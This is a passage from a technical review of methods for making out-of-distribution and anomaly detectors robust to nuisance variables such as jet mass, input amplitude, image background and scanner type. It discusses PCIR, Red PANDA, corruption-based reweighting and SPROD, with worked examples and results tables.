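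When λ was too large, some runs failed to detect the signal at all. Benne and colleagues chose λ using the simulated signal, which isn't possible in a real search for unknown particles. They suggest choosing the smallest λ that suppresses sculpting in background-only simulations. They tested only one type of signal, so the method may not preserve detection of other types.

Another approach maps the events to mass-independent variables before classification. LaCATHODE, which does this, gave the smoothest mass distributions in the same comparison but detected the signal less well. In *TRANSIT your events into a new mass* (2025), a classifier using the original features, including ΔR, sculpted the background, but one using mass-independent variables didn't. The published example comes from a single training run.

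Two other studies provide less evidence. In *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), an ordinary model and a mass-decorrelated one shared 72% of their most anomalous 0.1% of events, which suggests that mass wasn't the main reason for flagging them. In *Learning the Standard Model Manifold*, Patel and Dorigo (2026) found that removing a mass term from their loss raised AUROC by 13 points, from a weak 59%. They dismiss the gain as an effect of mass because the correlation between score and mass rose by 0.17. But the correlation started at −0.10, so if the change is signed, it ended at 0.07, which is closer to zero.

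### What amplitude does to each score

Input scale, another continuous nuisance, can mean either signal amplitude or object size. Signal amplitude is a factor that multiplies every value in the input, as when a recording gets louder. Object size is the share of the frame that an object fills. Doubling the amplitude turns an input x into 2x, but making a bird twice as large changes which pixels it covers, and multiplying x by a constant can't do that.

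The effect of amplitude follows from the structure of many networks. A ReLU network alternates linear layers with the function max(0, t), applied to each value. For any α above 0, max(0, αt) = α max(0, t), and a linear layer without biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, also passes the factor α through unchanged. Layer by layer, this gives

$$r(\alpha x)=\alpha\,r(x),\qquad f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

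Every column of the table except the last refers to an example input with logits (2, 1). The last column refers to a familiar input whose representation is a single feature, which is at its class mean of 10 and had a standard deviation of 5 in training.

| α | Logits | Top probability | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1, 0.5) | 0.62 | −1.47 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | −2.31 | 0 |
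| 2 | (4, 2) | 0.88 | −4.13 | 4 |

The predicted class is the same at every amplitude, so testing accuracy would not reveal that the scores change. A louder input scores as more familiar under softmax and energy, but as more novel under the distance. If all logits are negative, energy also scores the louder input as more novel. The distance can also fail to detect new classes. An input of a new class with a representation of 20 has a squared distance of 4, but at half the amplitude its representation equals the class mean and its distance is zero.

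The exact relation no longer holds when the network has biases. As α approaches zero, the logits approach f(0), which is the same for every input. For large α, the logits have the form αu + b, where u and b are fixed for a given input direction. Amplitude can therefore change the predicted class as well as the confidence. For example, suppose u = (2, 1) and b = (0, 3) at every amplitude. At α = 1 the logits are (2, 4), and the network predicts the second class with a probability of 88%. At α = 10 they are (20, 13), and it predicts the first class with a probability of 99.9%.

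Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a general version in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region. Unless two classes have identical slopes there, the top probability approaches 100% for almost every x, whatever the input shows. Pixel values have a maximum, so ordinary photographs can't be scaled up far, but a sensor signal may have a much wider range.

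### Normalising, augmenting or penalising

The most direct way to remove the effect of amplitude is to divide the input by its norm. Since αx/‖αx‖ = x/‖x‖ for any α > 0, the network gives the same output for x and αx, whatever its weights. Gandrakota and colleagues scaled every jet image so that its pixels sum to one, because they were interested in where the energy lies, not how much there is. CMS does the same with its jet images to reduce dependence on momentum.

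Normalisation removes only the factor it divides by. A dim photograph is often grainier than a bright one, and brightening it also amplifies the grain, so r(x) can still reveal the original amplitude. In the jet study, mass still affected the scores after the images had been normalised. Physicists can sometimes remove more of a nuisance's effect because they know how it acts on the input. *A robust anomaly finder based on autoencoders* (2019) uses a Lorentz boost, which recalculates the particles' momenta as a moving observer would measure them. The boost cut the correlation between an autoencoder's score and jet mass from 75% to 7%. The equivalent for object size would be to crop every photograph to the object and resize the crop, which requires finding the object first.

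Augmentation instead shows the network each training input at many random amplitudes with the same label. In a ReLU network without biases, this can't make the logits independent of amplitude, because f(αx) = αf(x) holds for any weights. A network with biases can learn to compensate, but only over roughly the range of amplitudes in training. For much larger amplitudes, Hein and colleagues' result applies again. Augmentation is easier to apply to object size, since random cropping and resizing don't require knowing where the object is. But like reweighting, augmentation doesn't guarantee that the nuisance is absent from r(x), so a distance score may still respond to it.

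In *Invariant Representation Driven Neural Classifier for Anti-QCD Jet Tagging* (2022), Cheng and Courville augmented and resampled W jets until their mass distribution matched that of QCD jets. A classifier trained on the result was better at flagging new kinds of jets. Without this step, a classifier can rely on whether the mass is near 80 GeV and neglect the other differences between the jets.

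The penalty would take z = log α and train the critic on true and shuffled amplitudes. If the amplitudes come from random augmentation, they are independent of the label from the start, and no weights are necessary. The architecture matters here as well. Without biases,

$$\log\lVert r(\alpha x)\rVert=\log\alpha+\log\lVert r(x)\rVert,$$

so changing the amplitude shifts the whole distribution of feature lengths. The representation can be independent of amplitude only if it is zero for every input, which also removes everything about the class. With biases the penalty can reduce the dependence over the training range, but as with jet mass, some is likely to remain.

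If amplitude is irrelevant to the task, normalisation removes pure amplitude differences exactly and with little computation, while the other two methods remove them only approximately. The penalty is more useful for a nuisance like jet mass, which depends on the whole pattern of energy in the image, so dividing the pixels by a single number doesn't remove it.

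## Methods that need fewer labels

The joint penalty requires a class label and a nuisance value for every training image, and many data sets lack one or the other. A factory may have thousands of photographs of intact products and know which camera took each one, but have no classes to sort them into. A bird archive may list the species in each photograph but not the background. In other cases, people have a trained network that they don't want to retrain. The methods for these cases each replace the missing labels with an assumption that can be wrong.

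### Normal examples from known environments

In anomaly detection, the training examples are all normal and have no class labels. Any other kind of input is an anomaly, the equivalent of an OOD input. An anomaly detector easily picks up nuisance features, because any feature the normal examples happen to share looks like part of being normal. In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank whose transactions mostly take place during business hours. A detector that relies on the time of day could miss a fraudulent payment at noon and flag a legitimate one at night.

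Their method, partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR), requires only the environment of each example, such as the hospital that produced an image. They derive it from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Let w be 0 for a normal example and 1 for an anomaly, and let e be the environment. For images of tissue, the graph has these arrows:

- w affects the content of the image, such as the shape of the cells.
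- e affects the style, such as the colour of the stain, and w may affect it too.
- Content and style both affect r(x), because the encoder sees the whole image.
- In some data, a hidden factor affects both w and e, for example when one hospital treats more cancer patients.

A representation is invariant if it depends only on the content. Carvalho and colleagues show that an invariant representation satisfies $r(x)\perp e$ without the hidden factor. With the hidden factor, the content itself varies between hospitals, because one of them has more tumours, and the condition becomes $r(x)\perp e\mid w$. Requiring full independence would then remove information about tumours, just as naive independence removes information about birds. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

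PCIR adds the following penalty to the loss of an existing anomaly detector:

$$\Omega=\sum_{e\neq e'}\text{MMD}\Big(p\big(r(x)\mid w=0,e\big),\;p\big(r(x)\mid w=0,e'\big)\Big).$$

Each term uses MMD, a kernel measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the normal examples of two environments. The condition should also hold for anomalies, but the training data contain none, so the method is called partial.

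Nothing therefore controls how the encoder treats anomalies. Suppose a feature is 0 for normal tissue in two hospitals, but for tumours it is 5 with one hospital's stain and 0.5 with the other's. The penalty on this feature is zero, yet a detector that uses it will find tumours easily in only one of the hospitals. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that constraining normal data is enough if w doesn't affect the style. The condition is plausible for digits on coloured backgrounds, where the colour has nothing to do with which digit counts as normal. It fails in the tissue example because tumours react differently to the stain.

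An invariant representation is also useless if it no longer contains what distinguishes anomalies. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with inputs $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$, where $x_3$ is the environment and an input is normal if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal and lie between 0 and 1. All the training data have $x_3=0$. The table compares three encoders by the distance from an input's representation to the nearest training representation.

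| Encoder keeps | Normal input (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Anomaly (0.5, 0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 0.07 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 0.07 |

An encoder that keeps only $x_1$ is invariant but doesn't register the anomaly. One that keeps everything detects it, but the new environment puts the normal input much further from the training data than the anomalous one. Only the encoder that keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranks the two inputs correctly. However, PCIR couldn't find this encoder in the example, because the training data come from a single environment and the penalty compares at least two.

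An encoder that gives every image the same representation would also satisfy the penalty. PCIR relies on the original detector's loss to prevent this, so the weight of the penalty matters. In a test with the digits 4 and 9 on three background colours, the representations separated by colour when the weight was 0. At a weight of 5, the colours overlapped and the digits stayed apart. At 150, the digits overlapped too.

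Carvalho and colleagues added PCIR to six anomaly detectors. STFPM and Reverse Distillation train a student network to reproduce a pretrained teacher's features on normal images, and flag images where the two networks' features differ. CFA and MeanShift adapt pretrained features to the normal images, while CSI learns features from scratch. The sixth detector, from *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022), already uses nuisance labels and is explained below.

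One test used Camelyon17, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals that stain their slides differently. The detectors trained on normal tissue from three hospitals and had to find tumours in images from the other two. The Waterbirds test treated one type of bird as normal and the other as the anomaly. Its training set had 3,498 normal birds on land and 184 on water. The table shows the average AUROC across the two unseen hospitals and the AUROC for Waterbirds pictures with a water background.

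| Detector | Camelyon17 without PCIR | Camelyon17 with PCIR | Waterbirds without PCIR | Waterbirds with PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 75.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% | 69.8% |
| Reverse Distillation | 70.9% | 71.5% | 61.7% | 72.3% |
| CFA | 60.1% | 60.3% | 70.5% | 75.9% |
| MeanShift | 71.5% | 73.9% | 62.9% | 72.6% |
| CSI | 55.6% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 67.4% |
| Red PANDA | 69.6% | 76.1% | 69.1% | 72.1% |

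Every detector improved on Waterbirds, by 3 to 11 points, though the size of any single gain is uncertain because the standard deviation over five runs reached 5 points. AUROC also rose by 1 to 6 points on pictures with the common land background. On Camelyon17, the gains ranged from almost nothing for CFA to about 6 points for CSI and Red PANDA.

Each AUROC compares normal and anomalous images from the same hospital or with the same background, so these figures don't measure false alarms caused by the environment. If a detector added the same large amount to every water picture's score, the AUROC among water pictures would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on land pictures would flag every water picture.

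The paper also contains errors. It names waterbirds as the normal type, but its counts of 3,498 and 184 are those of the landbirds in the original data set. It reports identical results for a two-hospital version of Camelyon17 and for a test on handwritten digits, so at least one of those tables must be wrong.

A separate experiment on small images of clothing changed the hue, texture, lightness and position of the test images. With all four changed, PCIR raised the AUROC of the five detectors by 2 to 6 points. On unchanged images, it lowered the AUROC of three of them by 1 to 2 points.

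Wrong environment labels weaken the penalty. For example, if two environments are equally large and 20% of the images in each carry the other's label, each labelled group mixes both environments, and MMD² falls to 36% of its correct value. If the labels are random, MMD² is zero for any encoder, so PCIR has no effect. Carvalho and colleagues also expect less benefit when environments are not clearly separated.

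A worse problem arises when the labels are accurate but the environments also differ in features that matter for the task. The Camelyon17 hospitals, for example, differ in their patients as well as their stains. If one hospital treats older patients, PCIR also pushes the encoder to discard the features of older tissue, and those features may be useful for recognising a tumour.

### Normal examples with nuisance labels

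Red PANDA also trains on normal examples only, but it uses labels for the attribute to ignore. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a detector for traffic violations. If all the taxi drivers in the training videos were women and all the bus drivers were men, an ordinary detector might flag a woman who drives a bus lawfully. They call such an input a pseudo-anomaly, meaning a normal input with a combination of attributes that didn't occur in training.

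The labels can take little effort to collect. With fixed cameras, the camera that took each picture is already recorded. For other attributes, a pretrained model can supply the labels. Cohen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to label pictures of shoes as photographs or sketches with 99.97% accuracy.

Training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and uses a contrastive loss, which pushes the representations of different images apart:

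$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\log\sum_{z_i=z_j}e^{\,\text{sim}(r(x_i),\,r(x_j))}.$$

Here sim measures how similar two representations are, and the sum includes only pairs of images with the same nuisance value. The loss therefore pushes photographs away from other photographs and sketches away from other sketches, but it doesn't push photographs away from sketches. All representations have length one, so they lie on a sphere, and each group tends to spread evenly over the whole sphere. Two groups that both cover the sphere evenly have the same distribution, so r(x) no longer reveals which group an image belongs to. An ordinary contrastive loss, which sums over all pairs, can spread the images evenly while still putting all the photographs on one half of the sphere and all the sketches on the other.

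Matching the two distributions doesn't ensure that a photograph of a boot lands near sketches of boots rather than sketches of sandals. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but report that corresponding images often line up in practice. Two further losses keep r(x) informative. One pulls together the representations of slightly altered copies of the same image. The other trains a generator to rebuild the image from r(x) and z. Because the generator is given z, the encoder doesn't need to store it in r(x), as with Moyer and colleagues' decoder. The novelty score is the distance from r(x) to the nearest training representation, and computing it doesn't require z.

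The experiments used three collections of images:

- Cars3D shows car models from different camera angles. The angle is the nuisance and five car models are anomalies.
- SmallNORB shows toy objects. The horizontal camera angle is the nuisance and several objects are anomalies.
- Edges2Shoes contains photographs and sketches of shoes. The type of picture is the nuisance and slippers are the anomaly, while photographs of sandals and sketches of boots are pseudo-anomalies.

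The table gives three AUROC figures for each method. The false-alarm column shows how often a pseudo-anomaly scores as more novel than a normal image with a familiar combination, so 50% is ideal. DN2 uses the pretrained features unchanged, and SimCLR is Cohen and colleagues' own method with a single contrastive loss for all images.

| Data set | Method | Anomalies against all normal images | False alarms | Anomalies against pseudo-anomalies |
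|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | DN2 | 94.6% | 56.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars3D | SimCLR | 78.0% | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Cars3D | Red PANDA | 98.5% | 50.6% | 98.0% |
| SmallNORB | DN2 | 90.8% | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| SmallNORB | SimCLR | 80.5% | 72.8% | 63.8% |
| SmallNORB | Red PANDA | 95.3% | 58.1% | 94.3% |
| Edges2Shoes | DN2 | 50.0% | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| Edges2Shoes | SimCLR | 56.7% | 64.2% | 51.0% |
| Edges2Shoes | Red PANDA | 78.1% | 71.1% | 71.9% |

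Red PANDA mainly helps to distinguish anomalies from pseudo-anomalies. On SmallNORB, its overall AUROC was 95.3%, almost the same as MeanShift's 94.8%, but its false-alarm figure was 58.1%, compared with 87.0% for MeanShift (50% is ideal). On Edges2Shoes, Red PANDA had a worse false-alarm figure than DN2 and SimCLR. This comparison makes those two look better than they are, because they barely detected anomalies at all, and even a detector that scored images at random would get 50%.

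All three collections are synthetic or curated. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind perform worse on ordinary images, and the PCIR experiments somewhat support this. On the unseen Camelyon17 hospitals, Red PANDA without PCIR had an AUROC of 69.6%, while STFPM, which uses no nuisance labels, had 75.3%.

If the nuisance labels are random, each group is a random sample of all the images, and the contrastive loss has roughly the same effect as SimCLR's single loss. The SimCLR rows therefore suggest how much bad labels could lower performance. On Cars3D, overall AUROC would fall from 98.5% to about 78%.

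Accurate labels can cause problems too, if the nuisance is correlated with the features that matter. When most photographs show sandals and most sketches show boots, giving photographs and sketches the same distribution of representations forces some sandals to share representations with boots. This is the same problem that naive independence has, but without class labels the trainer can't reweight the data to avoid it. Red PANDA worked when some combinations of object and nuisance value were missing from training, but Cohen and colleagues expect much worse results if different nuisance values have few kinds of object in common.

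### Class labels and a stand-in nuisance

When the classes are known, reweighting becomes possible again. The weights are p(y)/p(y | z), so the trainer needs to know how well the nuisance predicts the label but doesn't need nuisance labels. The trainer can estimate this from T(x), a copy of the image corrupted until the object is unrecognisable. If a network can still predict the bird type from T(x), it must be using something other than the bird. Suppose T(x) shows only a border of trees, and the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 10%. If the bird is in fact a waterbird, the image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, the same weight that exact labels gave a waterbird on land in the balanced example.

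Zhang and Ranganath tested this for OOD detection on Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image as the stand-in. Detection and balanced accuracy were comparable to those with exact background labels, both for maximum softmax probability with reweighting and for the Mahalanobis distance with the joint penalty. They show the comparison only in charts, so the size of any difference is unclear.

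Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a general method in *Nuisances via Negativa* and worked out when it is valid. They first proved that some extra knowledge is necessary. Any algorithm that learns only from inputs and labels from one training distribution will, on some task, do no better than chance on some test distribution, even though a robust classifier for that task would be 90% accurate on all of them. The proof constructs two tasks that can produce identical training data, although no classifier beats chance on every test distribution of both, so the trainer has to know which task the data came from. Knowing the nuisance can provide this information, and so can knowing what the object looks like, because it tells the trainer what to corrupt.

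Let v again stand for the features of the object itself. The corruption has to satisfy two conditions:

$$T(x)\perp v\mid z \qquad\text{and}\qquad y\perp z\mid T(x).$$

The condition on v means that the corruption destroys the object, so the corrupted image adds no information about the bird once the background is known. The condition on z means that the corruption keeps the nuisance, and T(x) still contains all the information the background carries about the label. Together, these conditions give p(y | T(x)) = p(y | z), which makes the weights the same as those that nuisance labels would produce.

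Puli and colleagues give an example in which both conditions hold. The input has three coordinates, two equal to z and one equal to −z, and the label is the position of the −z coordinate. With z = 3 and label 2, the input is (3, −3, 3). Shuffling the coordinates makes the position of −3 random, which destroys the label's signal. But the coordinates still sum to 3, so the nuisance is unchanged.

For real images, the conditions hold only approximately. If ε is the root-mean-square difference between p(y | T(x)) and p(y | z), the distribution produced by the stand-in weights differs from p⊥ by at most mε in total absolute difference. The factor m is an upper bound on 1/p(y | T(x)), so errors can do the most harm when the network gives some true labels a very low probability and those images get very large weights. Measuring ε requires nuisance labels.

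The experiments applied several corruptions to 224 × 224-pixel images. Patch shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them, which breaks up the bird's shape but leaves the water's texture. Central masking blanks out a square in the middle. One filter removes low frequencies, and another removes bright pixels. Random cropping and added noise served as comparisons because neither specifically targets the object.

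The table shows classification accuracy with reweighting alone, when the correlation between label and nuisance is 90% in training and reversed in the test. The X-ray task is to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two collections, and the nuisance is which collection an image comes from.

| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact nuisance labels | 87.2% | 81.7% |
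| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Central masking | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Frequency filter | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Intensity filter | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Added noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random cropping | 73.7% | 59.9% |
| None (ordinary training) | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On Waterbirds, three corruptions come within 0.3 points of the accuracy reached with exact labels, a gap smaller than the standard error. The patches were 14 pixels wide, and the mask left a border of the same width. On X-rays, the best corruption is 3 points less accurate than exact labels. These accuracies are for known classes, so the border test is the only direct evidence here about detection. A distance score would still need the joint penalty, as it does with exact labels, but with T(x) in place of z.

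The same corruptions also help Just Train Twice, which trains one network, finds the images it misclassifies and gives them more weight when training another. It assumes that the mistakes come from relying on the nuisance. Training the first network on shuffled patches makes this more likely, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 86.5% to 89.0%. Choosing the patch size for this test still required nuisance labels (the backgrounds) for the validation images.

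The effect depends on which of the two conditions fails. If the corruption leaves part of the object visible, such as a beak small enough to fit in one patch, the network predicts the label partly from the beak. The weights then make the beak uninformative, and the final classifier learns to ignore a real feature of the bird. If the corruption destroys the nuisance, the result is closer to ordinary training. In the extreme case where T(x) is pure noise, the network can only predict the base rates, so every weight is 1.

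In a less extreme example from Puli and colleagues, cows often appear alongside dogs. Shuffling the patches breaks up the dogs as well as the cows, so the weights can't correct for the dogs, and the final classifier may still rely on them. Border masks have a similar weakness when the nuisance is near the centre of the picture. Other methods use altered images without corrupting the object. NFAD, for example, uses them to estimate nuisance directions in feature space.

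### Correcting the score of a finished model

In 2025, Zohrabi and colleagues proposed SPROD, which leaves the network unchanged. It needs the training images and their class labels, but no nuisance labels, OOD examples or validation data, and it has no settings to tune. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it compares an input with class averages, which it calls prototypes. Its steps are as follows:

1. Scale every training representation to length one and average those of each class.
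2. Assign each training image to the class with the nearest prototype. Within each true class, separate the images that this gets right from those it gets wrong, and split the latter by the class it assigned to them. Average each group to get a new set of prototypes.
3. Move each image to the group of its own class whose prototype is nearest, then compute the averages again. This corrects groups that contain, say, a waterbird on land that step 2 happened to classify correctly.
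4. Score a new input by its distance to the nearest prototype of any group.

Each class can have at most as many prototypes as there are classes. Waterbirds has two classes, so it can have up to four prototypes in total, ideally one for each combination of bird type and background.

To see why this helps, suppose r(x) has two features. The bird feature is 1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds and 0 for boats. The background feature is 2 for water and −2 for land. If 90% of each bird type appears on its usual background, the class averages are (1, 1.6) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.6) for landbirds. For simplicity, the distances below leave out the scaling.

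| Image | r(x) | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to nearest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Duck on land | (1, −2) | 2.04 | 0 |
| Boat on water | (0, 2) | 1.08 | 1 |

With class averages, the duck on land scores as more novel than the boat. The duck is also nearer to the landbird average than to its own class average, so Step 2 puts it in a separate group. Adding that group's prototype reduces the duck's distance to zero and hardly changes the boat's. SPROD improves detection here because it no longer treats rare combinations of known features as novel. The background is still part of r(x) and contributes to every distance.

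Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other scores on five sets of shared-nuisance inputs, using a ResNet-50. Two of the sets were Waterbirds and CelebA. In the third, UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car, and the OOD images show the background and object without a car. Animals MetaCoCo has 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, and they held out two kinds as OOD in each round. Spurious ImageNet has pictures showing only a misleading cue, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. The table gives AUROC for SPROD and three of the other scores. KNN uses the distance to nearby training examples instead of to class averages.

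| Test set | SPROD | KNN | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.8% | 98.6% | 90.2% | 62.3% |
| CelebA | 61.6% | 54.5% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
| UrbanCars | 97.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 82.1% | 79.7% | 62.9% | 79.7% |
| Spurious ImageNet | 85.3% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Average | 85.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% | 61.9% |

SPROD had the highest AUROC on all five sets, but on three of them another score came within 0.2 points: KNN on Waterbirds, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on Animals MetaCoCo, and GradNorm on Spurious ImageNet. SPROD's main advantage is its consistency, since none of these other scores did well on every set. Its average FPR@95 was 49.1%, against 58.4% for KNN. On CelebA, however, SPROD still accepted 93.7% of bald men as familiar. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine other networks,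 and SPROD had the highest average AUROC with each of them.

Refining the prototypes may explain little of the method's success on Waterbirds. KNN did almost as well without refinement, and the class averages from step 1 were competitive when the background was uninformative. When background and class were 90% correlated, all versions got worse, but the full method declined the least.

The choice of network may matter more. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores. With a ResNet-18, SPROD reached 98.3%. From Zhang and Ranganath's charts, Zohrabi and colleagues read a figure below 90% for the Mahalanobis distance after reweighting and the joint penalty. The two groups generated their own versions of Waterbirds, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it raises the question of whether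 training on biased data and then removing the nuisance is better than not training on those data at all.

SPROD replaces nuisance labels with the assumption that misclassified images share a nuisance with the class they were mistaken for. If step 2 classifies every training image correctly, there are no groups to find, and the score is just the distance to the nearest class average. If the mistakes have unrelated causes, such as blur or wrong labels (which CelebA is known for), the average of the misclassified images may lie in a part of feature space that contains no familiar images, and novel inputs near it would then score as familiar.

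Spurious ImageNet fits the assumption poorly for another reason. Most of its misleading cues are each tied to a single class, such as bird feeders with hummingbirds, so they don't cause images of one known class to be mistaken for another. Zohrabi and colleagues note this mismatch, which may help explain why SPROD leads GradNorm by only 0.1 points on this dataset.

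## When nuisance and signal are entangled

The penalty, reweighting and the methods that need fewer labels all assume that training can remove the nuisance and leave the signal in place. This assumption fails when the two are entangled, meaning that removing one affects the other. The entanglement can be in the training data, if every waterbird happens to appear over water. It can be in the world, if the size of an organ in an X-ray depends on the patient's health as well as on the machine. Or it can be in feature space, if a network uses the same directions to represent a change of lighting and a scratch on a metal part. Collecting more varied photographs solves the bird problem, but not necessarily the other two.

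### When label and nuisance always coincide

Suppose the training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Bird type and background then determine each other. The table gives the classification loss and three penalties, all in bits, for representations that record only the bird type, only the background, or nothing.

| Representation records | Classification loss | Marginal penalty, I(r; z) | Conditional penalty, I(r; z \| y) | Joint penalty, I(z; r, y) |
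|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows for bird type and background are identical, so no combination of these terms favours the bird over the background. The marginal penalty removes the label from the representation because anything that predicts the bird also predicts the background, as Zhang and Ranganath point out. For λ above 1, the representation that records nothing has the lowest total. The conditional penalty has no effect because the background doesn't vary within a class, so even a classifier that uses only the background satisfies it. The joint penalty's critic receives the label, which already reveals the background, so the penalty stays at 1 bit whatever the encoder does and gives the encoder no useful gradient.

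Reweighting doesn't help either, because it can't create the missing combinations. Every image gets the same weight, so the data are effectively unchanged. Generating the missing images would require a model that can produce images of waterbirds on land without having been trained on any.

The failure sets in gradually as the correlation approaches 100%. If two equally common classes each appear on their usual background a share ρ of the time, the effective sample size is

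$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}=4\rho(1-\rho).$$

At ρ = 0.99, a set of 1,000 images has an effective size of about 40, and ten mismatched images carry half the total weight. At ρ = 0.999, the effective size is 4, and one mismatched image carries half the weight. Anything else specific to that image, such as the camera used or the bird's pose, then counts almost as much as the bird.

A small number of new images can therefore make a large difference. If the background matches the bird in all 1,000 images, adding 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water raises the effective sample size to about 190. Doubling the original collection with more matching images would take 1,000 new images and leave the correlation perfect.

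When the nuisance is an image, such as the border of each photograph, every value occurs only once and so with only one label. Puli and colleagues note that methods which match representations across nuisance values within a class can't work here, because most groups contain a single image. Methods that minimise the loss of the worst group encourage the network to memorise the training data when each group has only one image. NuRD avoids forming groups by training a network to estimate p(y | z), the probability of the label given the nuisance. This works if similar borders get similar estimates, so that a waterbird with trees around it can stand in for other waterbirds with similar borders. The combination is still missing if no waterbird in the training data has anything like trees around it.

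### When the nuisance carries signal

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background can be separated from the label because someone could photograph a waterbird on land. Some nuisances can't be separated this way. If a disease is defined by an enlarged heart, no X-ray can show the disease in a heart of normal size, and a method that treats heart size as a nuisance removes the information needed to diagnose it.

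More often, size is only a symptom of the disease. Suppose that half the patients have the disease, and that an organ is enlarged in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The organ's texture is a separate sign that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The best classifier follows size whenever the two signs disagree, and it is right 80% of the time. Reweighting makes size uninformative, so the resulting classifier uses texture and is right 70% of the time.

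Whether this is a loss depends on where the classifier will be used. If the link between size and disease is biological and holds everywhere, reweighting has lowered accuracy by ten points. But if the link came from how one hospital selected its patients, it might be reversed at another hospital, where 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy have an enlarged organ. There the original classifier would be right 20% of the time, and the reweighted one would still be right 70% of the time.

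The training data don't show which of these is true. Puli and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that is prone to change between training and use, and any single data set, they observe, has one fixed relationship between label and input. In one of their examples, from film reviews, a director's name goes with praise while the director's films are popular, so it is useful evidence in those years and misleading later. Someone has to judge how stable the relationship is before deciding whether to remove it.

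Signal and nuisance can also combine in one measurement. Suppose one X-ray machine shows hearts and chests at their true width, and another magnifies everything by 25%:

| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy heart | 12 cm in a 30 cm chest | 15 cm in a 37.5 cm chest |
| Enlarged heart | 15 cm in a 30 cm chest | 18.75 cm in a 37.5 cm chest |

The nuisance is the machine. If r(x) records only the width of the heart, a width of 15 cm could mean a healthy heart on the second machine or an enlarged one on the first. Joint independence requires healthy hearts to have the same representation on both machines, so 12 cm and 15 cm must map to the same value. The same requirement for enlarged hearts means 15 cm and 18.75 cm must also share a value. All three widths then have the same representation, so removing information about the machine also removes the diagnosis. If r(x) can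 also use the width of the chest, it can keep the diagnosis by storing the ratio of heart width to chest width, which is 0.4 for a healthy heart and 0.5 for an enlarged one on either machine.

Puli and colleagues give a general test for such mixing. It checks whether knowing the nuisance would improve a prediction of the label from the representation, on data in which label and nuisance are independent. Knowing the machine would improve a prediction from the heart's width alone, because a width of 15 cm is ambiguous unless the machine is known, but it would add nothing to a prediction from the ratio.

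Cropping out the nuisance is often impossible because, for example, scanners leave traces over a whole X-ray. Hospitals also rarely record all the factors involved, and two departments of one hospital may use different machines. For their pneumonia classifier, Puli and colleagues therefore used the outer four pixels of each 32 × 32 image as the nuisance. This border contains traces of the scanner but no sign of pneumonia. The penalty can then act on scanner traces within the lungs, but only those that also appear in the border.

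### Shared directions in feature space

Even when the data contain every combination and the nuisance carries no signal, a network may represent both along the same directions. A linear example shows how much detection this costs. Let v be a vector of length one that gives the direction in which the nuisance moves the features. Familiar inputs have variance 1 in every other direction and extra variance σ² along v, so their covariance matrix is

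$$\Sigma=I+\sigma^2 vv^{\top},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=I-\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,vv^{\top}.$$

A novelty displaces the features from the class centre by a vector δ at an angle θ to v. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$|\delta|^2\left(\sin^2\theta+\frac{\cos^2\theta}{1+\sigma^2}\right)$$

with v present, and |δ|² sin²θ after v is removed. The table uses |δ| = 3 and σ² = 9.

| Angle between novelty and nuisance | Before removal | After removal | Share lost |
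|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0% |
| 60° | 6.98 | 6.75 | 3% |
| 15° | 1.44 | 0.60 | 58% |
| 0° | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |

Removing the nuisance barely reduces the distance at 60°. At 15° it reduces the distance by more than half, but the distance was already small because the Mahalanobis distance divides any displacement along v by ten.

Removing v helps with familiar inputs under unusual conditions. Before removal, a normal input displaced by 10 along v, for instance by very harsh light, gains 100/10 = 10 in squared distance and scores higher than every novelty in the table. After removal, the displacement adds nothing, and the input scores lower than every novelty that is not exactly parallel to v.

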